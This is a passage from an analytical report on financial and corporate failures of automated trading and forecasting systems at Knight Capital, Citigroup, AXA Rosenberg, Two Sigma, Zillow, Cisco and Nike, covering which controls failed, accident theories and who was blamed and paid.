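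Prosecutors allege that Wu wanted a larger bonus. He received about $23 million for 2022, and says he earned $2.8 million in 2021. They also allege that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. Someone other than Wu would have had to repeat the tests to catch this, because locking the database would not have prevented it.

Wu denies responsibility for the losses. In a court petition in December 2023, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and claimed that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's findings about the database support his complaint about the controls. If such changes were common, his were less unusual than prosecutors suggest, but that would not explain why he allegedly tried to hide them.

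Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. They also want to seize his Manhattan apartment, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). Neither case appears to have reached a judgment.

### Why did nobody act sooner?

Rosenberg had a financial reason to hide the error. He owned or controlled 21 percent of the firm and received large payments from its fee income, which would have shrunk if clients had left. The SEC's head of enforcement accused him of "selfishly" putting his own interests first. But his stake also gave him a reason to keep the losses small. If the owners shared the eventual repayment in proportion to their holdings, his part came to about $46 million. Concealment made financial sense only if he thought the error was minor or nobody would find out. Pride in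 a model he had invented may have mattered as much as money, though the SEC made no finding about that.

Prosecutors describe a simpler incentive at Two Sigma, which paid Wu for results before it could tell whether they were genuine. Stempel reported that, according to the SEC, the firm had canceled $8 million of Wu's performance grants for 2021 and 2022 but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses. It could have canceled more if it had deferred more of his pay.

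It also seems that nobody at Two Sigma had both the authority and a strong reason to fix the database. Restricting access would have inconvenienced researchers every day, while the benefit would have been invisible unless someone misused the system. The firm's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, were also feuding, and a March 2023 regulatory filing warned that their dispute was hampering research and engineering projects. Wu attributed the weak controls to the dispute. It may explain part of the delay, but staff had given their warning at least two years before the filing.

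Two Sigma's founders gave up day-to-day management in 2024, but in October 2026 they were still arguing over who should run the firm, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma executive to exit amid ongoing founders' dispute*. One of the firm's funds nevertheless gained 16 percent that year through September. Investors who judge a firm by its returns would learn little about whether anyone is fixing its controls.

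At AXA Rosenberg, secrecy kept knowledge of the error among people who answered to Rosenberg. Only he and a "micro group" of trusted employees had full access to the model's code, and none of the group had any compliance duties. ai-CIO's *AXA Rosenberg Settles With SEC, Paying $242 Million for Hiding Computer Glitch* quotes the SEC's enforcement director as saying that such arrangements were common because firms wanted to protect trade secrets. That purpose was legitimate, but the secrecy also meant that compliance staff could not have found the error by reading the code. Even with access, they would probably have needed help to understand it.

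The firm's other checks were weaker than clients believed. The firm told them that its internal controls covered the research center that built the model, but its internal audit program did not cover the center. It also told them that the investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met.

The London team's work suggests that outsiders can investigate a secret model without owning the code. The team started from the clients' complaints and tested how the model behaved. It also discussed its findings with the employee who had discovered the error, so it is hard to know how far it would have got alone. Still, it had a different boss from the people keeping the secret, and its questions made the secret harder to keep.

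### Clients paid first

Most of these losses fell on clients before the firms paid anything. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay the full estimated loss of $216.8 million and to pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg himself paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The repayment was due by early April 2011, about 17 months after the last repair. Because it exactly matched the estimated loss, it seems to have included no compensation for the delay.

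Two Sigma voluntarily repaid its clients' losses too. Its penalty equaled about 55 percent of those losses, compared with 12 percent at AXA Rosenberg, even though AXA Rosenberg's chairman had ordered a cover-up.

### Would an independent reporting route have helped?

AXA Rosenberg's policy already required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any control failure that cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. The employee who found the error suggested telling one of these three people, but the chairman, Rosenberg, overruled him. The employee could still have told any of them, but that would have meant openly defying Rosenberg.

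The SEC settlement required a system for employees to report violations anonymously to a compliance committee. This might have shortened the delay in 2009, but anonymity offers little protection when only a few people know about the problem. The committee would also consist of senior executives from the same group of companies, and some of them might have deferred to a chairman like Rosenberg. The settlement also required the chief compliance officer to report material breaches to the board immediately, which looks more useful but still depends on someone telling the officer.

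Staff at Two Sigma had already reported the weakness. The firm needed a named person responsible for the repair, a deadline, and a rule that an overdue repair goes to someone who can order it. These would have helped more than another reporting channel. The firm could also have closed the database to everyone at once and restored access only to people who could justify it. Researchers who needed to change a live model would then have had a reason to press for a proper approval process.

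## Do the same controls fail in every case?

No single control failed in all six main cases, as far as the public record shows. The most common problem was slow or missing feedback. In five cases, the results of the system's decisions reached the system or its managers too late or never. In the four cases that regulators investigated, the firm also had poor change control, and its staff ignored or suppressed a warning.

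In the table below, "documented" means a regulator's findings or the firm's own filings support the entry, even if the firm settled without admitting anything. "Alleged" means the claim comes from a lawsuit or former employees. "Unknown" means the control may have worked, failed or never existed.

| Control | Knight | Citigroup | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma | Zillow | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
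| Hard limit where the firm commits money | Documented: none on total orders | Documented: none on the whole basket | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent check of output against input | Documented: none | Documented: failed | Documented: late | Alleged: late | Unknown | Alleged: missed duplicate orders |
| Change control | Documented: failed | Documented: failed | Documented: failed | Documented: failed | Unknown | Unknown |
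| Alerts with a named owner | Documented: e-mails unread | Documented: alerts not acted on | Documented: warning suppressed | Documented: warning shelved | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stop procedure | Documented: none | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged: suspect kept his access | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feedback from results | Documented: never reached the router | Documented: late | Documented: misread | Unknown | Documented: late | Documented: too late to cancel orders |
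| Review of precursors | Documented: too narrow | Documented: too narrow | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Growth target that overrode caution | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Alleged |

Zillow and Cisco account for half of the 22 unknowns, because what outsiders know about them comes from company statements, lawsuits and the press. The table therefore doesn't show that Zillow had better change control than Knight.

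*Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a paper on failed engineering projects, reports that accident investigations in different industries have found similar causes for very different events. Knight and Citigroup fit that pattern, since six of the eight controls failed at both firms. Zillow and Cisco both had slow feedback and were allegedly eager to grow, but there is little evidence that they had more in common.

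### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London desk sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake even though it had several controls that Knight lacked, including hard limits on individual orders, automatic suspensions, more than one monitoring team and a way to cancel a basket of orders.

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader wanted to offset part of the bank's exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that traders often used to build baskets of shares was down, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system, PTE. The trader put 58 million in the field for index units, each worth about $7,684, and PTE built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

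The trader did check the size, using a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed was also down, and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore repeated the number the trader had typed, with a minus sign in front, and could not have revealed the mistake. It showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, according to the FCA, but the trader looked only at this one.

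PTE then displayed its box of 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 that reported hard limits. The trader could override all the others with one click. The most useful message should have been the desk's warning for a whole basket above $100 million, but without price data it showed only that the total "cannot be found", and it was at the bottom of the list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the remaining total, $196 billion.

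The FCA's figures make it possible to follow the basket through each control.

| Control | Type | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Box of 711 warnings | Alert | Nothing |
| Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares on each stock | Hard limit | 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation showing $196 billion | Alert | Nothing |
| Rejection for missing data or closed markets | Automatic block | 7 orders worth $7 billion |
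| 284 messages about large orders | Alert | Nothing |
| Four suspension rules in the trading algorithm | Automatic block | 242 orders worth $163 billion, after selling had begun |
| Cancellation by the trader | Human action | The rest, including 42 unsuspended orders worth $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94 percent of the basket by value, and the alerts stopped none of it. The comparison is a little unfair, because firms design alerts to prompt a person, and a more careful trader would have cancelled at the first box. But the bank had made the alerts easy to ignore. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that traders often saw this box because of problems with market data. If nearly all such boxes are false alarms, a trader who dismisses every one will almost always be right.

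The limit on each stock failed because a basket of 349 stocks at up to $2 billion each could reach $698 billion, more than the whole mistaken order. Capping the total requires a separate limit, which the bank's New York desk had had since May 2013. London also had a second hard limit, which blocked any order larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading. It would have worked, but it applied only to orders that went straight to the exchanges, not to those that passed through the trading algorithm.

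### Fourteen minutes of selling

The algorithm spread its sales over the day, which gave the bank some time to intervene. It sold about $100 million of shares a minute, and the eventual loss of $48 million averaged roughly $3.5 million a minute. At that rate, if someone had acted on the 284 messages and cancelled the basket within two minutes, the loss would have been about $7 million.

The team that normally watched these orders was on planned leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the error, it had handed over to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. As European shares fell, that desk's staff answered clients' questions, telephoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out what was happening. They did not connect the fall with the bank's own orders, although the messages were on their monitoring system.

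A third team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error partly by luck, while checking a risk display at 9:07 to see that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The display showed a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and another three and a half minutes, which cost about $12 million at the average rate of loss. The regulators do not explain why the first attempts failed.

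Citigroup gave the London desk a $4 billion basket limit on May 13, 11 days after the error, so technical difficulty cannot explain why the desk had gone nine years without one. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trades.

### The earlier warnings

Citigroup had more warning signs than Knight, and more people had pointed them out. In May 2018 an exchange rejected both halves of a client's trade because they were too large. The monitoring desk resent part of the purchase but did not notice the rejected sale until after the market had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The bank's own review concluded that the monitoring system should rank alerts by size and urgency. The same desk was covering four years later when the 284 messages arrived.

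In August 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported that managers in another part of the London equities business did not monitor how traders overrode warnings, including those in PTE. They warned that "erroneous orders may be executed" and might disrupt the market. In November another audit tested 31 controls on the business that later made the 2022 error. Only eight were designed to prevent errors and the other 23 to detect them, and 28 of the 31 relied on manual work.

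An incident in May 2021 closely resembled Knight's. Staff had asked for some checks to be removed from the bank's order router because another system already performed them. A software bug switched off other controls at the same time, including the one against duplicate orders. The router later turned a single client order into more than a million, at about 600 a second, so the fault must have lasted about half an hour. The exchange noticed before the bank did. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives no figure for any loss.

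These incidents had different causes, and nobody could have predicted from them that a trader would confuse two fields. But each gave Citigroup reason to ask what would stop a bad order after an alert had failed. The SEC said Knight had "reacted to the events narrowly" after its test-data loss, and that criticism applies equally to Citigroup. It fixed the faults that each incident exposed but did not give London the limit that New York already had.

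Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors had raised, and in March 2021 it gave the regulator a list of 59 planned improvements to its trading controls. The length of the list may have been part of the difficulty, because a long list puts a missing basket limit alongside an incomplete inventory, although only the missing limit could let through an order for $444 billion. Staff also have to decide how seriously to take an incident that cost little. In *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025) interviewed members of a large defense organization and found that sorting errors into near misses and accidents involved a balance between anticipating trouble and learning from it afterward. Citigroup's November 2020 incident caused only a minor loss, but it showed that traders routinely dismissed the warning box.

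### Plainly wrong orders and plausible forecasts

Knight and Citigroup suffered execution failures, in which the output was plainly wrong at the time. Anyone could see that a $58 million sale should not become a $444 billion one, without knowing where share prices were heading. Zillow and Cisco suffered forecasting failures, in which each decision looked reasonable by itself. An offer of $420,000 for a house, or an order for another month's supply of chips, is a mistake only if the forecast behind it is wrong.

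Hard limits work well against execution failures because the errors are so much larger than normal business. A $4 billion limit was about 70 times the sale that Citigroup's trader intended and less than a hundredth of the one the trader entered. A limit of $1 billion or $40 billion would also have stopped the order, so the bank didn't need to calculate the level precisely.

A firm that relies on forecasts has no such gap to work with. Zillow's purchases rose two and a half times between the second and third quarters of 2021, which could have meant either success or a pricing error. A limit on each offer would have been almost useless, since a house that costs 7 percent too much is still an ordinary price for a house. What a firm can limit is its exposure, meaning the total it stands to lose if the forecast is wrong:

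*maximum number of unsold houses = largest acceptable loss ÷ (average price × plausible pricing error)*

If Zillow had been willing to lose $100 million and had allowed for a 7 percent error on $400,000 houses, it could have held about 3,570 unsold houses. It added 6,648 in the third quarter alone. The formula doesn't need a correct forecast, but someone still has to choose the plausible error, and people tend to choose a small one after a run of good results. A strict cap would also have reduced profits at Opendoor, which expanded almost as fast that summer and resold its houses for more than it had paid.

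Outside judgment could also have helped, but only if the outsiders had the relevant data. Jaeger's brief cites analysts who, in August 2021, attributed Zillow's surge in purchases to better pricing models. One wrote that the updates "seem to be working". The analysts were relying on the company's own explanation and, if Jaeger is right, did not know that managers were adding a percentage to the prices. The brief also claims that Zillow's executives had privately doubted their ability to forecast prices throughout the year. If so, Zillow had no rule requiring it to buy fewer homes when its executives had such doubts.

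The AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma cases share features of both groups. Their portfolios looked plausible, as in a forecasting failure, but the faults were mechanical. AXA Rosenberg's code was missing a conversion, and Two Sigma left a database unlocked. A firm with a forecasting system therefore needs mechanical checks on its code and settings as well as a limit on its exposure.

### Does human override help?

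Firms often describe a person's power to override a system as a safeguard. At Knight, nobody approved individual orders, and the staff who intervened made the fault worse by removing the good code. Zillow's investors allege that managers used overrides to raise prices that were already high enough. Target's analysts switched off automatic reordering to improve their own scores. Citigroup's trader used an override to release the mistaken basket, then stopped it 14 minutes later when nobody else had.

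It matters whether an override increases or reduces what the firm has at stake. Dismissing a warning or raising an offer commits more money, whereas cancelling an order commits less. A firm could let any trained employee stop a system but require a second person to approve a larger commitment. Citigroup had a similar rule for an automated quoting system, under which a risk committee had to approve changes to the limits. The software did not enforce this rule, so the rule, like an alert, could not block a change. Traders did not know they needed approval and made about 985 changes without it between January 2020 and February 2021. Thirty-one of the changes raised the maximum size of a quote.

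The distinction works best where stopping the system costs little. Target's analysts reduced the company's commitments by turning off reordering, but the shelves stayed empty. Knight's staff were also trying to make the router safer when they removed the new code. Disconnecting the router would have lost some customers' business that morning but cost far less than leaving it on.

Overrides also tend to outlast their purpose. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the start of the order. In March 2020, as the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent, and nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later. Zillow said it had adjusted its prices for a rising market and overshot when the market slowed. An expiry date would have forced both firms to reconsider these changes, but it might not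 have saved Citigroup much. The main index of the shares it was selling fell by just over 4 percent, so many of the stocks probably never reached the old 5 percent threshold.

### Perrow's inevitable accidents

Charles Perrow's theory of accidents fits the removal of the good code at Knight. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems in two ways. A system is linear if each part affects the next in a predictable order, as on an assembly line, and complex if a fault can spread through connections that nobody intended. It is loosely coupled if people have time and spare resources to deal with a fault, and tightly coupled if the next step follows before they can act.

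Managers of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled face contradictory demands. They need people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, because no rulebook covers every interaction in a complex system, but they also need strict central procedures, because tight coupling leaves no time to improvise. Perrow concluded that no organization could fully satisfy both demands. *It's time to step it up*, a paper on safety investigations in healthcare, explains that complexity and coupling determine how far an organization can rely on procedures and how far it can decentralize control.

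His theory explains part of what happened at Citigroup. Missing market data both corrupted the value field and removed the total from the basket warning, so two checks that looked separate failed together. If three checks each miss 1 percent of errors and fail independently, an error gets past all three once in a million times. If the first two always fail together because they share a data feed, an error gets past all three once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times as often.

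The theory is less convincing as a claim that controls cannot work. A basket limit that blocked any order whose value it could not calculate would have stopped this one despite the faulty data feed. Perrow could reply that another combination of faults would eventually have got past the limit. That may be true, but it is hard to test, and a firm that has one such loss in 50 years instead of five has still gained a great deal. Tight coupling also does not explain the largest losses. Cisco and Zillow had months to change course, although purchase commitments tied Cisco to an old forecast.

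*AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* makes a related objection to financial regulation. Rules that require order limits, testing and emergency stops assume that one firm's error directly causes a market disturbance, but disturbances can also arise from interactions among firms. A hard limit at each firm would not prevent a crash in which every firm's system behaved as intended. The objection hardly applies to Knight or Citigroup, whose losses began with their own faulty orders.

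### Reason's dormant faults

The psychologist James Reason offered a less pessimistic account, the "Swiss cheese" model. An organization has several layers of defense, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes or violations by frontline workers, from latent failures, such as bad design or management decisions, which can lie dormant for years.

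The distinction between active and latent failures fits the execution failures well. At Citigroup, the active failures were that the trader entered a number in the wrong field and dismissed the warnings. The latent ones included the missing basket limit, the badly designed warning box, the forgotten 15 percent threshold and a vacancy on the monitoring team that had been open for a year. At Knight, a technician missed one server, but the counter had been broken since 2005. Replacing the trader or the technician would have left the latent faults in place.

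The model is almost too easy to apply, because after an accident an investigator can describe any control that a firm lacked as a hole. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that a model's assumptions shape the analysis and therefore its results. The idea that holes line up by chance also fits AXA Rosenberg poorly, because its chairman knew about the fault and kept others from fixing it. The model is also of little use in analysing a forecast that every check would have passed.

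### The reply from reliable organizations

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control disputed Perrow's pessimism, because these organizations ran complex and dangerous operations with very few accidents. *It's time to step it up* lists the reasons they gave: staff had overlapping skills and responsibilities, exchanged information freely, trained and tested often, and brought different perspectives to a problem. On this view, people can make up for a system's weaknesses if the organization prepares them to.

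Citigroup had overlap on paper, with a second desk covering for the first and another team watching the market. But the covering desk did not ordinarily watch suspensions of the bank's own orders, and the other team's software hid most of the alerts. The overlap found on a carrier requires people who can do each other's jobs, while Citigroup's arrangements provided only for someone to be present. The bank also tested its trading systems only one at a time. Sending a test order through the whole chain could have shown how far a vastly oversized basket would get.

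Both sides can cite the May 2021 incident. Reliability researchers could point out that the bank lost a valuable backup when it removed overlapping checks. Perrow's supporters could answer that the overlap had made the router too complicated for anyone to remove one check safely. The two arguments are compatible, and both favor a few simple limits that software enforces, rather than many layers of warnings.

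The reliability research is less useful to a firm such as Zillow. An aircraft carrier's crew learns within seconds whether a landing has succeeded and practices often, while Zillow waited months for each resale and had never traded through the end of a boom like the one in 2021. Training cannot replace experience that nobody has had yet, so the amount a firm commits on the basis of a forecast matters a great deal.

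## Who was blamed, and who paid?

Shareholders paid for most of the losses at Knight, Zillow, Cisco and Nike, and thousands of employees at Zillow and Cisco lost their jobs. The chief executives stayed for at least 11 months after the losses. In public they mostly blamed a bug, an unpredictable market or a supplier. Only Knight appears to have paid a penalty to a regulator. Investors sued all four companies over what the companies had told them, not over how well the software worked.

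### What the chief executives said

Joyce, Knight's chief executive, gave a television interview the day after the loss. Bloomberg quoted him as saying "Technology breaks." Rexrode (2012), in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, reported another of his remarks that day: "You cannot keep people from doing stupid things." He may have meant Knight's staff or people in general, but either way he portrayed the error as one no manager could have prevented. Yet he had publicly criticized Nasdaq for the technical problems in Facebook's stock market debut that May.

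By September Joyce was describing the loss as a lesson for the industry. "We paid a big price for a better outcome," he told a conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). He also promised to appoint a new risk officer, which suggests he no longer thought such errors were beyond a manager's control.

Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed forecasting. The company also said its algorithm's "observed error rate" had been "far more volatile" than expected, according to *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in the investors' suit. Zillow told the court that it did not reveal the manual overlays until November 9 and 17, 2021, at least a week after it announced the closure. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have thought an algorithm had failed, without knowing that managers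 had been changing its prices.

At Cisco, Chambers described the fall in orders as greater than a "100-year flood", the Los Angeles Times reported. A 100-year flood is one with a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. Even taken literally, that is a weak excuse for not planning, because the risk adds up to almost 10 percent over a decade. A 1 percent annual chance of losing $2.25 billion costs an average of $22.5 million a year. Cisco could have justified spending up to that amount annually to remove the risk, for example by paying suppliers for the right to cancel orders.

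Cisco also could not have known how rare the slump was, because its years of rapid growth went back only to about 1990, too short a record to distinguish a once-a-century event from one that happens every 15 years. There were warning signs, though, as internet companies had been failing for nearly a year. Chambers was right that the fall was unusually steep, but that does not explain why Cisco had promised to buy so many parts.

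Nike could blame its software supplier, i2. Phil Knight, Nike's chairman and chief executive, complained, "This is what you get for our $400 million, huh?" Koch quoted the remark in a 2004 *CIO* article about a much larger overhaul of Nike's systems, of which i2's planning software was only one part. The supplier publicly blamed Nike's customization of the software. Three years later a Nike vice president, Roland Wolfram, described the episode to Koch as a "speed bump".

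### Knight's penalty and rescue

The SEC's order refers to the technician who missed the eighth server only as "one of Knight's technicians". The agency charged Knight with lacking the controls that would have caught the omission, not with the omission itself. It named no individual as a respondent, partly because the market access rule places its duties on the broker.

Knight's accidental trades also broke two rules on short selling. A broker must label short sales and must find shares to borrow before making them, and the router sending the unintended orders did neither reliably. Besides the $12 million penalty, the SEC issued a formal reprimand, called a censure, and required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

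Knight Capital's $12 million penalty was less than 3 percent of its trading loss. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Pfeifer, 2013) reported that Knight's successor, KCG Holdings, would pay it. A spokeswoman wrote that KCG was glad to leave the episode behind, according to KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*. By then, most of the firm's owners had bought in after the error, so the penalty fell largely on people unconnected with the error.

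Knight's old shareholders had already lost far more. The share price fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days. On August 6, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that six firms, including its rival Getco and its customer TD Ameritrade, had invested $400 million. In return, they received preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, 85 percent below the price before the error. HousingWire reported that conversion would give them about 267 million shares, or 73 percent of the company.

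These figures give a rough idea of who bore the cost. If 267 million shares were 73 percent of the total, the old shareholders had about 99 million, which had been worth about $1 billion on July 31. Getco took over Knight the following July in a deal worth $1.4 billion, according to McCrank's *KCG paid chief executive Coleman $10.4 million for 2013*.

| | Value before the error, or sum invested | Share of the $1.4 billion deal | Change |
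|---|---|---|---|
| Old shareholders (27 percent) | $1,020 million | $380 million | −$640 million |
| Rescuers (73 percent) | $400 million | $1,020 million | +$620 million |

The estimate assumes that the rescuers converted all their preferred shares and that everyone received the same price per share. It also treats the old shareholders as one group, although many sold when the price was lowest. Even so, it shows that the emergency financing cost the old shareholders a great deal on top of the trading loss. The rescuers took a real risk, since customers had stopped sending orders and Knight might have gone bankrupt. But the old shareholders had no time to look for better terms.

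Joyce kept his job at first. He said the new investors supported him and his management team, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012). The rescue brought three new directors onto the board, but Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K/A Annual Report* for 2012 still listed Joyce as chairman and chief executive. After the merger, Getco's chief executive, Daniel Coleman, ran the combined firm. Joyce became executive chairman and resigned two days after the deal closed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013). Coleman praised Joyce in a statement that did not link his departure to the loss.

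Investors sued Knight and some of its senior executives in October 2012. They alleged that the company had claimed to manage its risks carefully while it lacked basic controls, according to *Knight Capital Group, Inc*, a case summary by Saxena White, one of their law firms. The SEC later confirmed in an order that many of these controls were missing. Two months after the order, the investors filed a revised complaint, but the parties settled for $13 million, less than 2 percent of the $750 million fall in Knight's market value. The court approved the settlement in July 2015 without having ruled on Knight's motion to dismiss the case.

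Such a low figure is consistent with the SEC's findings, because missing controls do not prove deceit. Investors had to show that executives either knew their statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. The SEC had accepted that Joyce sincerely believed Knight complied with the market access rule, and that belief would have been a good defense at trial.

### Zillow's five-year lawsuit

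When Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, it also said it would cut a quarter of its workforce, about 2,000 people. A cut of that size must have included many people besides the managers who set prices. Zillow's share price fell 32 percent in two days.

The investors' lawyers, Hagens Berman (2026), filed the suit on November 16, 2021, two weeks after the closure. The case took almost five years to settle, partly because the district court paused it during Zillow's appeal (*Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Zillow's accounts).

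| Date | Step | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| August 23, 2024 | District court certifies a class | People who bought shares from August 5 to November 2, 2021 may sue together |
| September 26, 2025 | Ninth Circuit upholds the certification | The judge had not abused his discretion |
| January 6, 2026 | Ninth Circuit refuses a rehearing | The certification stands |
| July 2026 | District court sets a trial for September 2027 | Only the date |
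| October 5, 2026 | Supreme Court declines to hear the case | Nothing about whether Zillow misled anyone |
| October 28, 2026 | Zillow announces a $212.5 million settlement | Nothing yet, because a judge must approve it |

None of these steps tested whether the pricing algorithm was any good, and a trial would not have tested it directly either, because the suit alleged securities fraud. To win, the investors had to prove that Zillow's executives had knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements, and that investors had lost money as a result. US securities law does not forbid a company to overpay for houses. If Zillow had announced in August 2021 that managers were adding up to 7 percent to its offers to buy more homes, investors would have had little basis for a claim about these overlays, even if Zillow had then lost as much.

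Jaeger, the lead plaintiff, testified that he trusted the Zestimate and did not care how the algorithm worked. He bought 9,000 more shares on November 2, after the first bad news, because he was "very excited" about the company. Zillow argued that this made him a poor representative of the other investors. The district court disagreed, reasoning that someone who buys at a reduced price may still have been misled into paying a higher one earlier.

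Most of the appeal concerned the link between what Zillow said in August and what it revealed in the autumn. The investors claimed that the August statements had kept the share price from falling, rather than raising it, so the later drop showed how inflated it had been. Zillow replied that disclosure of the overlays could not have caused the drop, because the price fell before anyone outside the company knew about them. The Ninth Circuit held that the statements and the later disclosures did not have to match exactly. Zillow had spoken of progress in its pricing models and then closed the business because it could not forecast prices, and the court found this close enough for the investors to proceed as a class.

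Zillow asked the Supreme Court to decide how close the match must be. The court's docket, *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026), lists supporting briefs from business groups and former SEC officials. *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* (Wolfe, 2026) quotes the US Chamber of Commerce's warning that the appeal ruling would expose companies to costly lawsuits. It also quotes Zillow's defense that it "made a business decision" and disclosed the risks.

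The settlement is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Class certification greatly increases what a company could lose at trial, so a cautious board might settle even a case it expected to win. Zillow settled 23 days after the Supreme Court turned it down, with the trial still 11 months away. The timing suggests the size of the class influenced the decision more than any new evidence about the overlays did. But $212.5 million is more than a company would normally pay to settle a frivolous claim.

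*Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action over failed real estate venture* (Stempel, 2026) reports that insurers will pay about $48 million and Zillow, which admitted no wrongdoing, will pay the remaining $164.5 million or so. After a deduction for their lawyers, the money goes to people who bought shares during those three months in 2021. Zillow's portion comes at the expense of its current shareholders, so an investor who bought in September 2021 and never sold will help fund their own compensation.

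The investors also sued three executives, including Barton and Jeremy Wacksman. Barton remained Zillow's chief executive until 2024, when Wacksman succeeded him. The company may have had good reasons to keep both men, since its core business of property websites had survived.

### Cisco and Nike

Cisco laid off 8,500 workers, or 18 percent of its staff, and paid students to give up job offers they had already accepted. Its share price had fallen by 76 percent by May 2001, which also left many employees with worthless stock options.

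Chambers lost less than he had gained during the boom. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had exercised more than $150 million in stock options in the year before the collapse. In 2001 he cut his salary to $1, which cost him little by comparison, and he stayed as chief executive until 2015. Keeping him was defensible, since Cisco recovered and he had learned from an expensive mistake. But a chief executive who can sell shares at the top of a boom has much less to lose from overexpansion than the employees.

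Investors sued Cisco in April 2001, largely over how it had achieved its sales. They alleged that the company had inflated its revenue by lending financially weak customers more than the equipment cost, knowing that some would never repay. Cisco called the suit groundless, and the head of its financing unit said such loans were typical in the industry. In 2006 the company agreed to settle for $91.75 million. The settlement therefore provides almost no evidence about Cisco's demand forecasts, though if the allegations were true, sales to customers who could not pay would have made those forecasts too high.

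According to Koch, Nike's shares fell 20 percent after it announced the problems with its planning system, and investors sued the company. Shares in i2, the supplier, also fell sharply. i2 had more to lose from the dispute than Nike, because shoe buyers seldom care how a company plans production, while i2's potential customers cared a great deal whether its software worked.

| | Knight | Zillow | Cisco | Nike |
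|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's explanation | Software bug and human error | Unpredictable house prices | A slump worse than a "100-year flood" | Software from i2 |
| Regulator's penalty | $12 million | None known | None known | None known |
| Investors' suit | Settled for $13 million | Settled for $212.5 million, if approved | Settled for $91.75 million | Filed in 2001 |
| Fall in share price | 75 percent in two days | 32 percent in two days | 76 percent from its peak | 20 percent |
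| Job cuts | Unknown | 25 percent of staff | 18 percent of staff | Unknown |
| Chief executive left the post | 2013 | 2024 | 2015 | 2004 |

The falls in share price reflect much more than the software's errors. Cisco's shares fell along with those of most technology companies, and Knight's fell partly because investors feared bankruptcy.

### Experiments on blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. In her metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected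 and left the pilots to handle a situation they did not understand.

Elish's case histories show that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, but they don't show how often this happens. Knight's technician could easily have been blamed this way, yet the SEC held the firm responsible. British regulators likewise fined Citigroup for inadequate controls, although early press reports had focused on the trader's typing. At Zillow and Cisco, the chief executives blamed events outside the company, and employees lost their jobs although no one had accused them of causing the failure.

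In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people can avoid blame by letting someone else decide. Participants were in groups of four. One person could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and a partner and 1 each to the two recipients. That person could also let the partner choose, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the recipients could then pay to reduce the other members' earnings.

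The recipients mostly punished whoever chose the unfair split, even when the first person had made that outcome likely by delegating the choice to a partner with the same incentive. People also delegated much more often when the recipients could punish them, which suggests that they delegated partly to avoid blame.

This plausibly explains why an executive might accuse a supplier. But the partner in the experiment could choose the fair split, whereas i2 did not decide how many shoes to order. Nike chose the software, customized it and placed the orders. The experiment also used small sums and strangers who never met, so the effect may be larger or smaller at a large company with a reputation to protect.

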